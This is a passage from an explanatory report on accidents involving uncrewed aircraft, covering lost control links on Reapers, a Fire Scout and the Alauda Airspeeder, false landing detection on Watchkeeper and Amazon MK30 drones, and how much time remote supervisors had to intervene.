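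Pilots on board can also receive false information, and being in the aircraft helps them detect some errors more than others. The stick shaker falsely warned both Lion Air crews of a stall. They could not sense the angle of attack themselves, so being on board gave them little protection against that error. A pilot on board can much more easily tell whether an engine is running.

On 28 September 2022, a Reaper crashed at Creech while its pilot was practising a landing. The pilot was relying mainly on the picture from the aircraft's targeting camera, which can swivel. Near the ground, the camera swung sharply downwards without a command, a change of view that a pilot looking out of a cockpit would not have experienced. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the pilot began to climb away but was disoriented and set the throttle to idle, so the aircraft lost speed as it rose. Air Combat Command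 reported that the crew included an instructor pilot and an instructor sensor operator. An instructor in the room might have saved the aircraft at Nogales, but at Creech the crew had only seconds to react, and the instructor's presence was not enough. A fixed camera might have prevented the crash, because its view would have stayed on the runway.

### Software that takes off and lands

The Air Force has since reduced how much Reaper crews must fly by hand near the ground. Software called the Automatic Takeoff and Landing Capability can now take off and land the aircraft, so a pilot need not judge a landing from a camera picture. This removes some opportunities for error, but the pilot must still set up the controls correctly and be ready to use them.

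A later Reaper was lost in Africa even though it had the automatic landing software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* reports that investigators found two main causes, both in the pilot's handling of the throttle. The pilot missed a throttle adjustment on the checklist, then did not realise in time that the aircraft needed more power.

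## Loss of the control link

Most of the crews who misread or mishandled a console had a working link to the aircraft. When the link fails, a remote crew may know what to do but be unable to do it. The aircraft in this section all had conventional, rule-based automation. Its abilities ranged from flying stored emergency routes, on the Reaper, to little more than holding the aircraft level, on a racing prototype.

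### How a link fails

The uplink and the downlink can fail separately. If only the uplink fails, the crew can watch a problem develop but cannot act on it. The crew may still be able to send commands if only the downlink fails, but they cannot see the effect.

Near its base, an aircraft usually communicates by direct radio, which needs a clear path between the antennas. A hill or the horizon can block that path. The aircraft's own wing or fuselage can also block it during a turn, which engineers call masking. A directional antenna sends its signal in a narrow beam, so it must keep turning to point at the station. Other transmitters can drown out the signal by accident (interference) or on purpose (jamming). Cables and connectors wear out, and crews sometimes choose the wrong frequency, power setting or antenna.

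A fault that pre-flight checks could have caught may become apparent only near the ground. Air Combat Command's *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A Reaper crash* describes a January 2023 accident at Victorville, California, in which a contractor's crew lost its connection to a Reaper too close to the runway. The aircraft landed hard and ran off the side of the runway. During the pre-flight checks, the pilot had failed to notice that one system was outside its limits.

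Some losses are never explained. A Predator disappeared over Afghanistan in May 2009, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Predator Dropped Comm Link* reports that investigators ruled out weather, crew performance, fuel and maintenance but did not find out why the link had failed. Another Predator lost its satellite link in September 2017, about 16 hours into a mission. The crew never restored the link, and 16 months later the Air Force still did not know where the aircraft was, according to Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019). If the wreck is missing, investigators have little evidence, because the data that would explain the failure is normally sent over the link that failed.

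### Why a local crew lands the aircraft

A satellite link allows the mission crew to sit on another continent, but it delays both their commands and the video they see. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, at a height of 35,786 kilometres. A command must therefore travel at least 71,572 kilometres to go up to the satellite and down to the aircraft, which takes at least 0.24 seconds at the speed of light (299,792 kilometres per second). The video of the aircraft's response takes as long to come back, so the pilot cannot see the result of a control movement for at least 0.48 seconds. If the station and the aircraft are both at the edge of the satellite's view, the delay is about 0.56 seconds. Compressing the video and passing it through ground networks adds more.

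A half-second delay hardly matters in cruise, but on a landing at 100 knots the aircraft covers about 25 metres in that time. A pilot who sees the nose drop will pull back, see no response and pull harder. By the time the pilot sees the first correction take effect, the second is already on its way, and the nose rises too far. The pilot then pushes forward, again too late, and the swings can grow.

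The launch crew avoids this problem by using direct radio from beside the runway, where the signal arrives in well under a thousandth of a second. Automatic landing software also avoids it, because the computer making the corrections is on the aircraft.

### Seventy-two seconds

Engineers describe the reliability of a control link by its availability, the share of the time that it works. Over a 20-hour flight, a link with 99.9% availability is down for a total of 72 seconds, during which nobody on the ground can command the aircraft.

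If a control link dropped out for 72 seconds in total, in one-second gaps spread over the cruise, it would probably do no harm, but a single gap at touchdown would be more dangerous. At Kanoya Air Base in Japan in August 2023, a Reaper lost its uplink for 15 seconds during a landing and was destroyed. If that had been the only interruption in a 20-hour flight, the link would have been available 99.98% of the time.

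If every 20-hour flight had one 15-second gap in the link at a random moment, the chance of the gap overlapping a given 30 seconds around the landing would be 45 in 72,000, or 1 in 1,600. In a fleet making several thousand such flights a year, this would happen more than once a year on average. The real odds may well be worse, because gaps are more likely when the aircraft is low, with more hills and buildings between it and the antenna, and when it turns to line up with the runway.

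### What the aircraft does by itself

If a gap lasts long enough, the aircraft starts its lost-link procedure, which typically takes it back to base along a stored route, to a place where a crew can regain contact by direct radio. The details vary by aircraft and mission. The U.S. Air Force report on the Kanoya accident sets out the Reaper's version:

1. The uplink drops, and a set waiting time passes without its return.
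2. If the aircraft is below a set altitude, it climbs, usually in line with the runway.
3. Once it reaches that altitude at a chosen waypoint, it begins its stored emergency route.
4. If the uplink returns at any point, the procedure resets. A pilot who was flying by hand when the link failed is immediately flying by hand again.

During take-off or landing, a variant called high-speed lost-link logic sets full engine power and makes the aircraft go around, to get it away from the ground and people. The reset in step 4 still applies.

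### Kanoya, 22 August 2023

A launch crew of a pilot and a sensor operator took over the Reaper from its mission crew about 16 minutes before landing. They planned to use the automatic landing software, but the aircraft was too high on the approach, so the pilot decided to land by hand. The decision later mattered because the reset returns control to the pilot's levers only if the pilot was using them when the link failed.

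| Seconds after touchdown | Uplink | Aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Working | Touches down normally | Pilot moves the throttle to ground idle |
| 3 | Lost | Sets full power and starts a go-around | Receive a loud beep and a red warning, and the camera switches to infrared |
| 12 | Lost | Leaves the runway | Throttle still at idle |
| 18 | Restored | Cuts power to match the throttle | Throttle still at idle |
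| 22 | Working | Stalls and starts to descend | Throttle still at idle |
| 29 | Working | Descending | Pilot pushes the throttle fully forward and raises the nose steeply |
| 33 | Working | Hits the runway | |

The aircraft was six seconds into a climb, with its nose up and little speed, when the engine went to idle. The aircraft slowed until the wing stalled, and raising the nose further made the stall worse. The impact damaged the landing gear, and the aircraft veered off the runway and hit a light box, losing a wingtip. Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost a $21.5 million aircraft.

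The crew had 15 seconds to prevent this. They could have pushed the throttle forward while the link was down, which would have had no immediate effect but would have matched the throttle to the aircraft's own setting when the link came back. They could also have switched off the ground data terminal, which would have kept the link down and left the automation in control. Reaper launch crews everywhere treated these two actions as standard and discussed them before every departure or arrival. The cockpit transcript shows that the pilot knew about disconnecting the terminal. The sensor operator was supposed to check the throttle and pitch settings but did not.

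Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025) attributes the accident to the loss of the uplink and the crew's failure to carry out and verify the go-around. The full report is less clear about what the crew understood. The recordings suggested that they saw the aircraft going around but did not know that the lost-link logic was flying it. But the board also cited an overlooked warning, which it defines as disregarding a warning that the person had accurately perceived and understood. Both findings can be true only if the crew understood that the uplink was lost but did not connect this with the climb.

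The crew had experienced link problems every day of their deployment, and the board concluded that they should therefore have been ready. But the daily problems may also have made them less ready, because a warning that comes every day and leads to nothing is easy to discount. CBP and its contractor had discounted the frozen consoles in the same way before the Nogales crash.

The board did not list the automatic return of control as a cause, although the crash depended on it. If the uplink had never failed, the crew would have stopped on the runway. Once it had failed, the aircraft would probably have climbed away safely if the link had stayed down. Instead, control passed from the software to a lever that nobody had moved, much as control at Nogales passed to a console with its lever in the wrong position. Makers of industrial controllers have long dealt with this problem through "bumpless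 transfer", which makes the two settings match before control changes over. The Reaper could have kept its go-around power until the pilot's throttle agreed with it or the pilot accepted control, a step that would have delayed a pilot who urgently needed control by only a moment.

Maintainers had also been trying to fix the link for weeks. They replaced a snapped fibre-optic cable at the ground station in July and an antenna on the aircraft on 12 August. The day before the crash, someone reported that the antenna was slow to swivel towards the ground terminal in turns and that this was breaking the link. The aircraft passed its operational checks each time. After the accident, General Atomics tested eight of the aircraft's components. One antenna cable, which maintainers had replaced ten days before the crash, had a damaged connector and was close to complete failure. The faulty cable had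 forced the crew to use an antenna arrangement poorly suited to landing. The ground terminal was also misaligned, and its fibre-optic connection had degraded. The company could not work out how the uplink had come back.

The board found no fault with the maintenance procedures, which suggests that the checks were too weak to show whether the link would hold during a landing. A pilot on board could have braked without any of this equipment. Of the Reaper accidents discussed so far, Kanoya supports the weakening hypothesis most clearly, because the aircraft's only fault was in its communications.

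### When the aircraft leaves its planned route

At Kanoya, the lost-link logic worked as designed. In two earlier cases, an aircraft that had lost its link kept going the wrong way, and other people had to intervene.

On 13 September 2009, a Reaper crew lost control of an armed aircraft on a combat mission over Afghanistan. Harwood, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, explains that the crew could no longer connect to the aircraft or send it commands. It flew on towards Tajikistan. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield, whose crew shot the Reaper down with a missile, as Air & Space Forces Magazine later reported from documents disclosed by WikiLeaks. The wreck hit a remote mountainside, and the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* mentions no reports of civilian injuries or damage.

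The remote crew could still detect the problem, and commanders on the ground could still decide how to respond, but they needed the two-person crew of a fighter to carry out the decision. This worked because the fighter was within reach and the land below was nearly empty, but a civil operator has no such backup.

The US Navy had a milder case on 2 August 2010, when operators lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. Its software should have brought it back to base, but it flew north-west, according to FlightGlobal (2010). It travelled 23 miles, entered restricted airspace and came within about 40 miles of Washington. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) reports that it was out of control for about 20 minutes.

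The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, which made it abandon the routine and carry on. If so, the fault occurred, as at Kanoya, while control was passing between people and software. Such faults are hard to find by testing because two events must coincide within a short time. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours by the time of the incident.

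Several people helped recover the aircraft. The operators moved to another ground control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter at nearby Webster Field. Navy controllers kept the Federal Aviation Administration informed throughout, and CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that the agency knew it was a Navy aircraft. The helicopter's transponder was also transmitting the lost-communications code. Afterwards the Navy restricted flights and modified the software, so the correction reached the rest of the fleet. This is one of the better examples supporting the moving hypothesis, though the second station mattered most, and it helped only because the helicopter's radio still worked.

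### A stop command that did nothing

The Airspeeder, a prototype built by the small Australian company Alauda, had no stored route to follow. It was a three-quarter-size version of a racing aircraft that would eventually carry a pilot. It had four propellers, ran on a battery and weighed 95 kilograms. On 4 July 2019 the company flew it at Goodwood Aerodrome in West Sussex before about 200 guests, while 35,000 people attended a public event a mile away.

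*Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, reconstructs an Airspeeder's flight from video because the aircraft carried no data recorder. About 65 seconds after take-off, the aircraft levelled off without a command. The pilot realised he had lost control and told the colleague beside him, who tried to operate the "kill switch" by entering a command on a laptop, but it had no effect. The aircraft climbed for more than four minutes to roughly 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then its battery ran down, and it fell into a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses without hurting anyone.

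#### Why it climbed

If the control link failed, the Airspeeder's flight controller held the throttle at its last setting and levelled the aircraft. Alauda stated in its safety documents that the aircraft would then gradually lose height and crash-land. But the Airspeeder was climbing in a turn when the link failed. A tilted quadcopter uses part of its thrust to move sideways, so levelling it at the same power directs more of that thrust upwards. The Airspeeder could therefore come down only once its battery was flat, up to eight minutes after take-off.

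Alauda had chosen this behaviour to keep the aircraft stable while the pilot tried to reconnect. In its assessment, the company rated a radio failure as potentially catastrophic but "improbable", and did not consider what would happen if the kill switch failed as well.

#### Why it did not stop

The kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency, so a single radio fault would not disable both it and the control link. But Alauda had wired it so that power kept flowing to the flight controller unless the switch cut it. If the switch failed, the aircraft kept flying normally, and nobody on the ground could tell that the switch had failed because its radio link ran only one way. If Alauda had wired it the other way, a failed switch would have stopped the motors at once. Alauda wanted to avoid losing a controllable aircraft to a faulty switch, but the AAIB thought a crash inside an empty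 display area was the smaller risk.

The switch had worked on the ground before take-off. The company had also checked the signal strength around the display area the day before, but only for the flight controls. During that check, the control box was outside the aluminium airframe, which might have blocked some of the signal.

Investigators could not establish why the main link failed. They thought the most likely causes were interference or a failure of the onboard control system. The transmitter was set to 10 milliwatts, a hundredth of the power Alauda had used in Australia. In open air that cuts the range to about a tenth, which the AAIB still expected to be enough for this flight. British rules did not allow airborne use of the frequency, which mobile networks also used. The control box had come from a second prototype that had landed hard the day before, and nobody had inspected the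 box in detail.

Interference could not have cut off a pilot on board whose controls were connected by wire, but a broken control box might have, since the motors took their commands from it.

#### Two seconds to react

Even if the switch had worked, there would have been very little time to use it. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, had limited the flight to a height of 20 metres and a speed of 11 metres per second. At those limits, an Airspeeder with its motors cut would hit the ground in two seconds, 22 metres further on. To keep it inside the 45-metre safety strip beside the display area, someone would have had to trigger the switch within 2.1 seconds.

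The crew could not complete Alauda's procedure that quickly. The pilot had to repeat "dark" over the radio, try to regain the connection by moving, and only then call for the kill switch. The aircraft also flew at up to 25 metres per second that day, more than twice the limit. At that speed it would have travelled 50 metres after the motors stopped, even if the crew had reacted instantly.

The AAIB concluded that stopping the motors automatically as soon as the link failed would have been safer. The designers, rather than the crew, would then have decided when to stop the motors, which makes sense for an aircraft that stays over a cleared strip of grass. On a Reaper, the same rule would cause a crash every time the link dropped briefly over a town.

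The regulator had a chance to catch these problems earlier. CAA staff noticed that the aircraft lacked a return-to-home function and other recovery systems, so they restricted where and how it could fly. But those limits depended on a kill switch they had not examined. They issued the permission the day before the accident without meeting the company or inspecting the aircraft. An inspection could have revealed the exposed wiring and poor soldering. Once the Airspeeder was climbing, the only useful actions left were clearing the roof terrace and warning air traffic control.

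### Current practice and rules

Reaper crews still rely on procedure to guard against the link returning when it is unwanted. In August 2025, the crew of the Reaper with the chafed wire disabled the command link, the kind of precaution the Kanoya crew had omitted.

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), published in August, proposes US civil rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the final version was still under review at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

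Under the proposal, a "flight coordinator" would give the aircraft high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying it directly. DLA Piper (2025) records complaints from industry groups that this effectively rules out traditional piloting. At Kanoya, the aircraft received an old throttle lever position when the link returned. That could not happen under the proposal, because there would be no throttle lever on the ground. A fault like the Fire Scout's would still be possible, because a high-level command can also arrive just as the software is changing modes. A coordinator without manual controls also could not take over if the automation malfunctioned while the link was working.

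The proposed rule would also require operators to report losses of control and unplanned landings, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. The National Transportation Safety Board had asked for similar reports after the Nogales accident. Such reports could show how often a lost-link procedure returns an aircraft to base, which accident files cannot.

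The proposal would also shift some of the work of avoiding collisions to pilots of other aircraft. A crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Ryan notes that the agency reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the agency's planning for preventing collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. A pilot without the right equipment might have to spot a small drone by eye, and if the drone had lost its link, its coordinator could not steer it out of the way.

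## Software that wrongly sensed the ground: Watchkeeper and the Amazon MK30

An uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link must land by itself, and many do so even when the link is working. Onboard software must then detect when the aircraft has reached the ground. In both the British Army's Watchkeeper programme and Amazon's delivery drone programme, the software registered a landing while the aircraft was still in the air.

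Actions that are safe on the ground can destroy an aircraft in flight. After touchdown, a winged aircraft should use its tail to press the nose wheel onto the runway so that it can steer, but the same tail movement at 20 feet puts it into a dive. A delivery drone should stop its propellers when it is on its pad, but stopping them at 200 feet makes it drop. Software that misses a real touchdown can also send an aircraft back into the air when it should be stopping.

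### How Watchkeeper detects a landing

Watchkeeper is a surveillance aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan, which Thales UK developed with the Israeli company Elbit. It has conventional, rule-based automation. An onboard computer moves all the control surfaces, and the crew in the ground control station can only send it commands. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the British military safety regulator's report on a crash in 2015, a normal landing has five steps:

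1. At the "connect point", where the approach begins, the computer turns on two laser altimeters under the fuselage.
2. The aircraft descends on a 3° slope. At 7 metres it flattens its descent and lines up with the runway.
3. When the altimeters read less than 1 metre, the computer opens a "ground touch window" and starts looking for signs of a touchdown.
4. The computer subtracts the pitch rate (how fast the nose is rising or falling, in degrees per second) from a measure of vertical acceleration. If the result stays above 7 for a tenth of a second, the computer records a touchdown.
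5. The computer checks for a bounce, records the aircraft as on the ground, presses the nose down and idles the engine.

The test in step 4 works because the main wheels jolt the aircraft upwards as they hit the runway, while the nose drops. As a safeguard, the computer abandons the landing and goes around if the aircraft is not rolling freely within 2.8 seconds of the window opening.

The older Hermes 450 used a mechanical switch on its main landing gear to detect the ground, and a Watchkeeper prototype had the same switch. Thales removed the switch because some had failed on the Hermes, and because Watchkeeper had to use rough landing strips that were likely to damage it. The production aircraft still has a switch on its nose wheel, which stops the crew from using a powerful laser or the radar while the aircraft is on the ground. The flight computer does not use that switch to decide whether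 the aircraft has landed.

### A landing at 10 to 15 feet, October 2014

On 16 October 2014 a Watchkeeper was approaching West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. Its crew were civilians from UAV Tactical Systems, the joint venture that makes the aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. FlightGlobal reports that precautions the crew had taken because of the weather led the computer to register a landing while the aircraft was still 10–15 feet up. The aircraft pitched sharply nose down and was damaged beyond repair.

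The Defence Safety Authority explains that the computer normally abandons the landing if the two laser altimeters disagree. A crew can override that, and the computer then relies on GPS instead of the altimeters for height. To allow for GPS errors, it opens the ground touch window at 20 metres instead of 1. In the 2014 accident, it wrongly detected a touchdown inside this taller window.

One way to override the abort was a setting called master override, which makes the aircraft continue landing despite any faults it detects. In March 2015, Thales briefed the Ministry of Defence on the use of master override in this accident. The Army resumed flying Watchkeeper from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire that month.

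### Three approaches in cloud, November 2015

On 2 November 2015 an Army crew launched a Watchkeeper from Boscombe Down in fog, with visibility of 150 metres. The pilot and the payload operator, who works the sensors, had just finished their training. Their captain saw the fog as a good chance to show them the aircraft's radar, which works through cloud. Forecasters had expected the weather to improve slightly, but it did not. When the aircraft returned to land, the ground radar that normally guides it to the runway was out of order, so it had to use GPS.

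A laser altimeter times how long light takes to bounce back. At the connect point, about 110 metres up, the ground was beyond the altimeters' effective range of 50 metres. Cloud just below the aircraft reflected the light instead, and on all three approaches both altimeters read less than a metre.

On the first approach, these readings opened the ground touch window, but the computer did not detect a touchdown. The time limit expired after 2.8 seconds and the aircraft went around.

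On the second approach, the computer did detect a touchdown. The aircraft had reached the connect point above its planned slope, so it pitched down quickly to get back onto the slope. The same thing happened on the final approach, when the nose dropped at up to 12° per second. At that rate, any acceleration value above −5 passes the test, because −5 − (−12) = 7, so the computer could register a landing without a jolt from the runway. On the second approach, the computer then recorded a bounce, the time limit expired again, and the aircraft went around.

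The crew discussed the problem with the officer who had authorised the flight and selected master override so that the aircraft would not abandon its next approach.

| Time before impact | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 min 8 s | In the circuit | Crew selects master override |
| 62 s | 362 ft | Altimeters read 0.34 m and 0.94 m, and the ground touch window opens |
| 60.8 s | Above 325 ft | Computer records a touchdown, then a bounce |
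| 59.2 s | Above 325 ft | Time limit expires, but the override prevents a go-around |
| 58.5 s | 325 ft | Computer records the aircraft as on the ground |
| 22.5 s | 136 ft | Altimeters disagree, and the computer stops using both |
| 1.7 s | 23 ft | Aircraft reaches the height for flattening its descent |
| 1.45 s | Just below 23 ft | Tail surfaces push the nose down |
| 0 | Ground | Aircraft hits the runway 35° nose down |

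The aircraft slid for about 120 metres. Nobody was hurt, but it was too badly damaged to be worth repairing.

The false "on ground" status had no visible effect for nearly a minute. The aircraft kept to its slope because the computer carried out the landing steps in order, and the actions for an aircraft on the ground came only after the 7-metre point. By then the computer had rejected both altimeters as unreliable, but it had kept the "on ground" status that their readings had helped create.

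### What the overrides removed

Two safeguards could have stopped the landing near the connect point. One makes the aircraft go around when it seems too close to the ground. A false altimeter reading would have triggered it, and the unnecessary go-around would have been harmless. But cloud often triggered it too, so the crew's reference cards listed overriding it as a step for landing in low cloud. The crew had done this before the first approach, using the "altitude deviation" override because a known fault had swapped its function with that of the "ground proximity" override.

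The other safeguard, the 2.8-second limit, had saved the aircraft twice in the previous quarter of an hour, but it looked to the crew like a fault that kept preventing a landing. It had no override of its own, so the crew could disable it only with master override, which also disabled the remaining automatic aborts. One of these would otherwise have made the aircraft go around at 136 feet, when the altimeters disagreed.

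Thales recommended using master override when going around would put more lives at risk. At Boscombe Down no other aircraft was due to fly that afternoon, and the Watchkeeper had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and flown for less than five. The captain still felt under pressure. The landing slot ended at 16:00, darkness was approaching, and the crew thought air traffic control was becoming annoyed with them. The inquiry found nothing in the recordings to support that impression, and judged that the controllers would probably have extended the slot. The crew did not discuss waiting for a gap in the cloud. The inquiry thought they expected a safe landing because there was a routine procedure for low cloud.

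Master override did not disable the crew's abort button. Pressing it at any time in the 57 seconds between the false landing and the dive would have made the aircraft go around and reset its status to "in air". The crew had time to press it but did not know that they needed to.

A "land status timeout" message appeared on their screens on every approach, and "air jump", the term for a bounce, appeared briefly on the second and third. An aircraft cannot bounce at 300 feet, so someone who knew the landing logic could have worked out that the computer had wrongly detected a touchdown. But that logic was hard to learn, and even the investigators had to consult Elbit's specification, which they could read only under the companies' supervision.

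A pilot on board would not necessarily have done better. The aircraft flew a normal approach until the last second and a half, so a pilot would have heard and felt nothing unusual before then. Once the nose dropped, the pilot would have had less time to react than the Qantas captain had in 2008. This crash is therefore weak evidence that the crew's distance from the aircraft was the problem. The crew needed to see the computer's "on ground" status, and a pilot in a cockpit without that display would have been equally unaware of it.

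### A pilot stops a go-around, June 2018

Two more Watchkeepers were lost in 2017. Janes reports that one stalled after ice in an air-pressure probe disrupted its flight controls, and that investigators believed a computer fault had left the other without a working backup.

The next loss came on 13 June 2018, as a Watchkeeper of the 47th Regiment Royal Artillery was landing at Aberporth, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135*. It touched down beyond its intended point, but the computer did not register the landing, the opposite of the error in 2014 and 2015. Forces News, citing an inquiry report released under freedom of information rules, says that the computer abandoned the landing near the end of the runway, and the aircraft powered up and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at a height of 12 metres, and the aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree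 900 metres beyond where it should have landed.

The inquiry concluded that the aircraft "would have completed its automatic go-around" and that the crew could then have commanded another approach. Forces News reports this as what would have happened "had the crew of the aerial vehicle taken control", but the finding makes sense only if it describes what would have happened had the crew not intervened, because the aircraft was already climbing and needed its engine to continue.

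Watchkeeper's computer made a mistake and then responded to it safely, but the pilot's command stopped that response. The aircraft would have survived if the crew had done nothing. A Reaper also lost power during an automatic go-around at Kanoya in 2023, but in that case the crew had failed to move a lever before the link returned.

That would have been hard to see at the time. Stopping the engine can be the right decision when an aircraft is about to run off the end of a runway, and becomes dangerous only once the aircraft has left the ground. A pilot on board would have felt the wheels leave the runway. A remote pilot needs a display that makes the change equally obvious, for example by showing that the aircraft is going around and warning that an engine cut will cause a crash.

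### Two delivery drones, December 2024

Amazon's MK30 has six propellers and carries about 5 pounds. It flies itself from takeoff to landing, rising vertically and then cruising like an aeroplane. In an emergency, its perception system can search for a clear place to land. The two crashes in December 2024 resulted from a wrong altitude reading and an automatic shutdown that relied on it.

*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025), a Bloomberg report, describes the accidents. Shortly before 10:00 on 16 December, an MK30 dropped a package at a mock house on Amazon's test range at Pendleton, Oregon, and returned to its landing pad. Its propellers stopped at 217 feet, and it fell to the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 fell the same way from 183 feet.

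Each drone measured its height with lidar, which bounces laser light off the ground. Claims Journal reports that faulty lidar readings made the software treat the drones as landed, so it stopped the motors. Citing National Transportation Safety Board documents, it reports that a software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. It also says light rain was falling. But the board's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

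It is therefore uncertain whether rain contributed, but the software update clearly did. The board's statement of probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, does not mention rain and attributes the loss of engine power in flight to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

Amazon suspended MK30 flights soon afterwards, though it said the crashes were not the "primary reason". FLYING reports that the company was concerned because it had found that dust in the Arizona desert could interfere with the drones' altitude sensors. The Federal Aviation Administration approved changes to the altitude-sensing system in March 2025, and deliveries resumed in April.

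### The switches Amazon removed

The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath as well as lidar. Landing pushed the prongs in, which operated switches. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the navigation system confirmed a landing if two of these three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading could not have stopped the motors by itself, because both prongs would still have been extended.

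Amazon's engineers left the prongs off the MK30. Claims Journal could not establish why, but it notes that engineers often remove parts to reduce cost and weight. The MK27 was also meant to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet. Three people familiar with the matter said the prongs might have prevented the crashes.

Amazon called this account "misleading". Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said that Amazon had found other ways to do what the switches did, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than earlier models, and that regulators had reviewed and validated the design.

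Amazon is right that nobody has shown what an MK30 with switches would have done. Prongs can jam or bend, as Thales found with the Hermes switch, and a new drone might not have used the old voting rule. The MK30 could also be safer overall despite being more vulnerable to this fault. But the case for switches is strong when the lidar gives a false reading at 200 feet, because rain, dust or a bug in the lidar software would not push in a metal prong. Kudrna also said the company had used several sensor inputs to ensure that one errant lidar reading could not cause an accident. If Amazon already had that protection in December, it evidently did not work.

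### How long a supervisor had

For each loss, the table gives the time between the action that made the crash unavoidable and the impact, and any earlier opportunity to intervene. The fall times for the MK30s come from √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. They ignore air resistance, which would lengthen the times slightly.

| Loss | From the final action to impact | Earlier opportunity |
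|---|---|---|
| Watchkeeper, 2014 | Probably about a second, from 10–15 ft | Before landing, when choosing the override |
| Watchkeeper, 2015 | 1.45 s | 57 s with a false "on ground" status |
| Watchkeeper, 2018 | A glide from 12 m | A few seconds of climb, during which no action was needed |
| First MK30, 2024 | About 3.7 s | None known |
| Second MK30, 2024 | About 3.4 s | Four minutes after the first crash |

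Once an MK30's motors had stopped, its supervisor had under four seconds, which was too little time to notice the fall, understand it and restart six motors soon enough for them to stop the descent. A pilot on board would have felt the drop at once but would have had no more time to act. In the 2015 Watchkeeper accident, the crew had nearly a minute and a working abort button. More time would not have helped them, because they lacked the information that would have made them press the button. In 2018 the supervisor's own command caused the loss, so a faster response would only have made the crash happen sooner.

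These problems need different remedies. The fastest failures need an automatic safeguard, as Bainbridge argued. A better display could have helped the 2015 crew. Training and a clear indication of the go-around would have helped the 2018 crew more than another way to take control.

It is harder to say whether human oversight could have saved the second MK30. Someone who saw the first drone fall could have told the second to stay in the air while staff looked for the cause. That would have required a rule to hold the whole fleet after any unexplained crash, since the four minutes between the crashes were not enough to diagnose a software fault. Such a rule could also help in accidents like the one in Arizona in 2025, when two MK30s hit the same crane within minutes of each other. But it might not have saved the second drone at Pendleton, which would have had to land with the same software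 before its battery ran out.

### How to catch a false landing

An extra sensor protects an aircraft only if it fails for different reasons from the existing sensors. Watchkeeper had two laser altimeters, but the same cloud could cause false readings in both. Suppose each gave a false reading on one approach in 1,000. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on one approach in a million. If cloud caused every error and always affected both, they would both be wrong on one approach in 1,000. The second altimeter would then add no protection, and the aircraft would be as dependent on a single source as the 737 MAX was.

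Watchkeeper already had air-pressure and GPS height readings, which cloud could not distort. When the lasers read less than a metre at the connect point, these readings showed the aircraft more than 300 feet up. The inquiry criticised the software for not comparing them with the laser readings. A rule that rejected any landing recorded above, say, 100 feet would have prevented the 2015 accident without new hardware.

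That rule would not have prevented the 2014 accident, because the aircraft was only 10–15 feet up and GPS height can be wrong by that much. A switch that the wheels press is more useful close to the ground. The computer could have used the one on the nose wheel, but this would have confirmed the landing slightly late because the main wheels normally touch first.

If more sensors have to agree, one broken switch could make the computer miss a real landing. The computer did miss one in 2018, for a different reason. This error is less dangerous than sensing a landing too early, because an aircraft that fails to detect a touchdown can usually go around if it has fuel and its crew do not intervene, whereas one that stops its motors at 200 feet cannot recover. Designers should therefore require strong evidence before the software treats an aircraft as landed, and less before it treats one as flying.

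Engineers can find faults that designers overlook by feeding false altimeter readings into a simulator at every stage of an approach and checking that the aircraft keeps flying. After the 2014 crash, such a test would have had a good chance of exposing the fault at the connect point, where the software accepted readings from beyond the altimeters' effective range. Thales set out possible modifications in June 2015, but the faulty logic was still in use when a second Watchkeeper crashed that November. The inquiry into the first crash had not yet reported, and the Ministry of Defence published its report, *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016), nine months after the second crash. The second inquiry recommended changing the software so that it could not record a landing while the aircraft was still in flight.

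Amazon's drones crashed while the company was testing a software upgrade on its own range, where they were unlikely to hurt anyone. This somewhat supports the moving hypothesis, because test staff could find the fault without relying on a supervisor to react in four seconds. They could have found it more cheaply by replaying recorded lidar data through the new software, or by flying one drone with the update and checking its altitude readings before launching another.

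## Operator workload, boredom and supervising several aircraft

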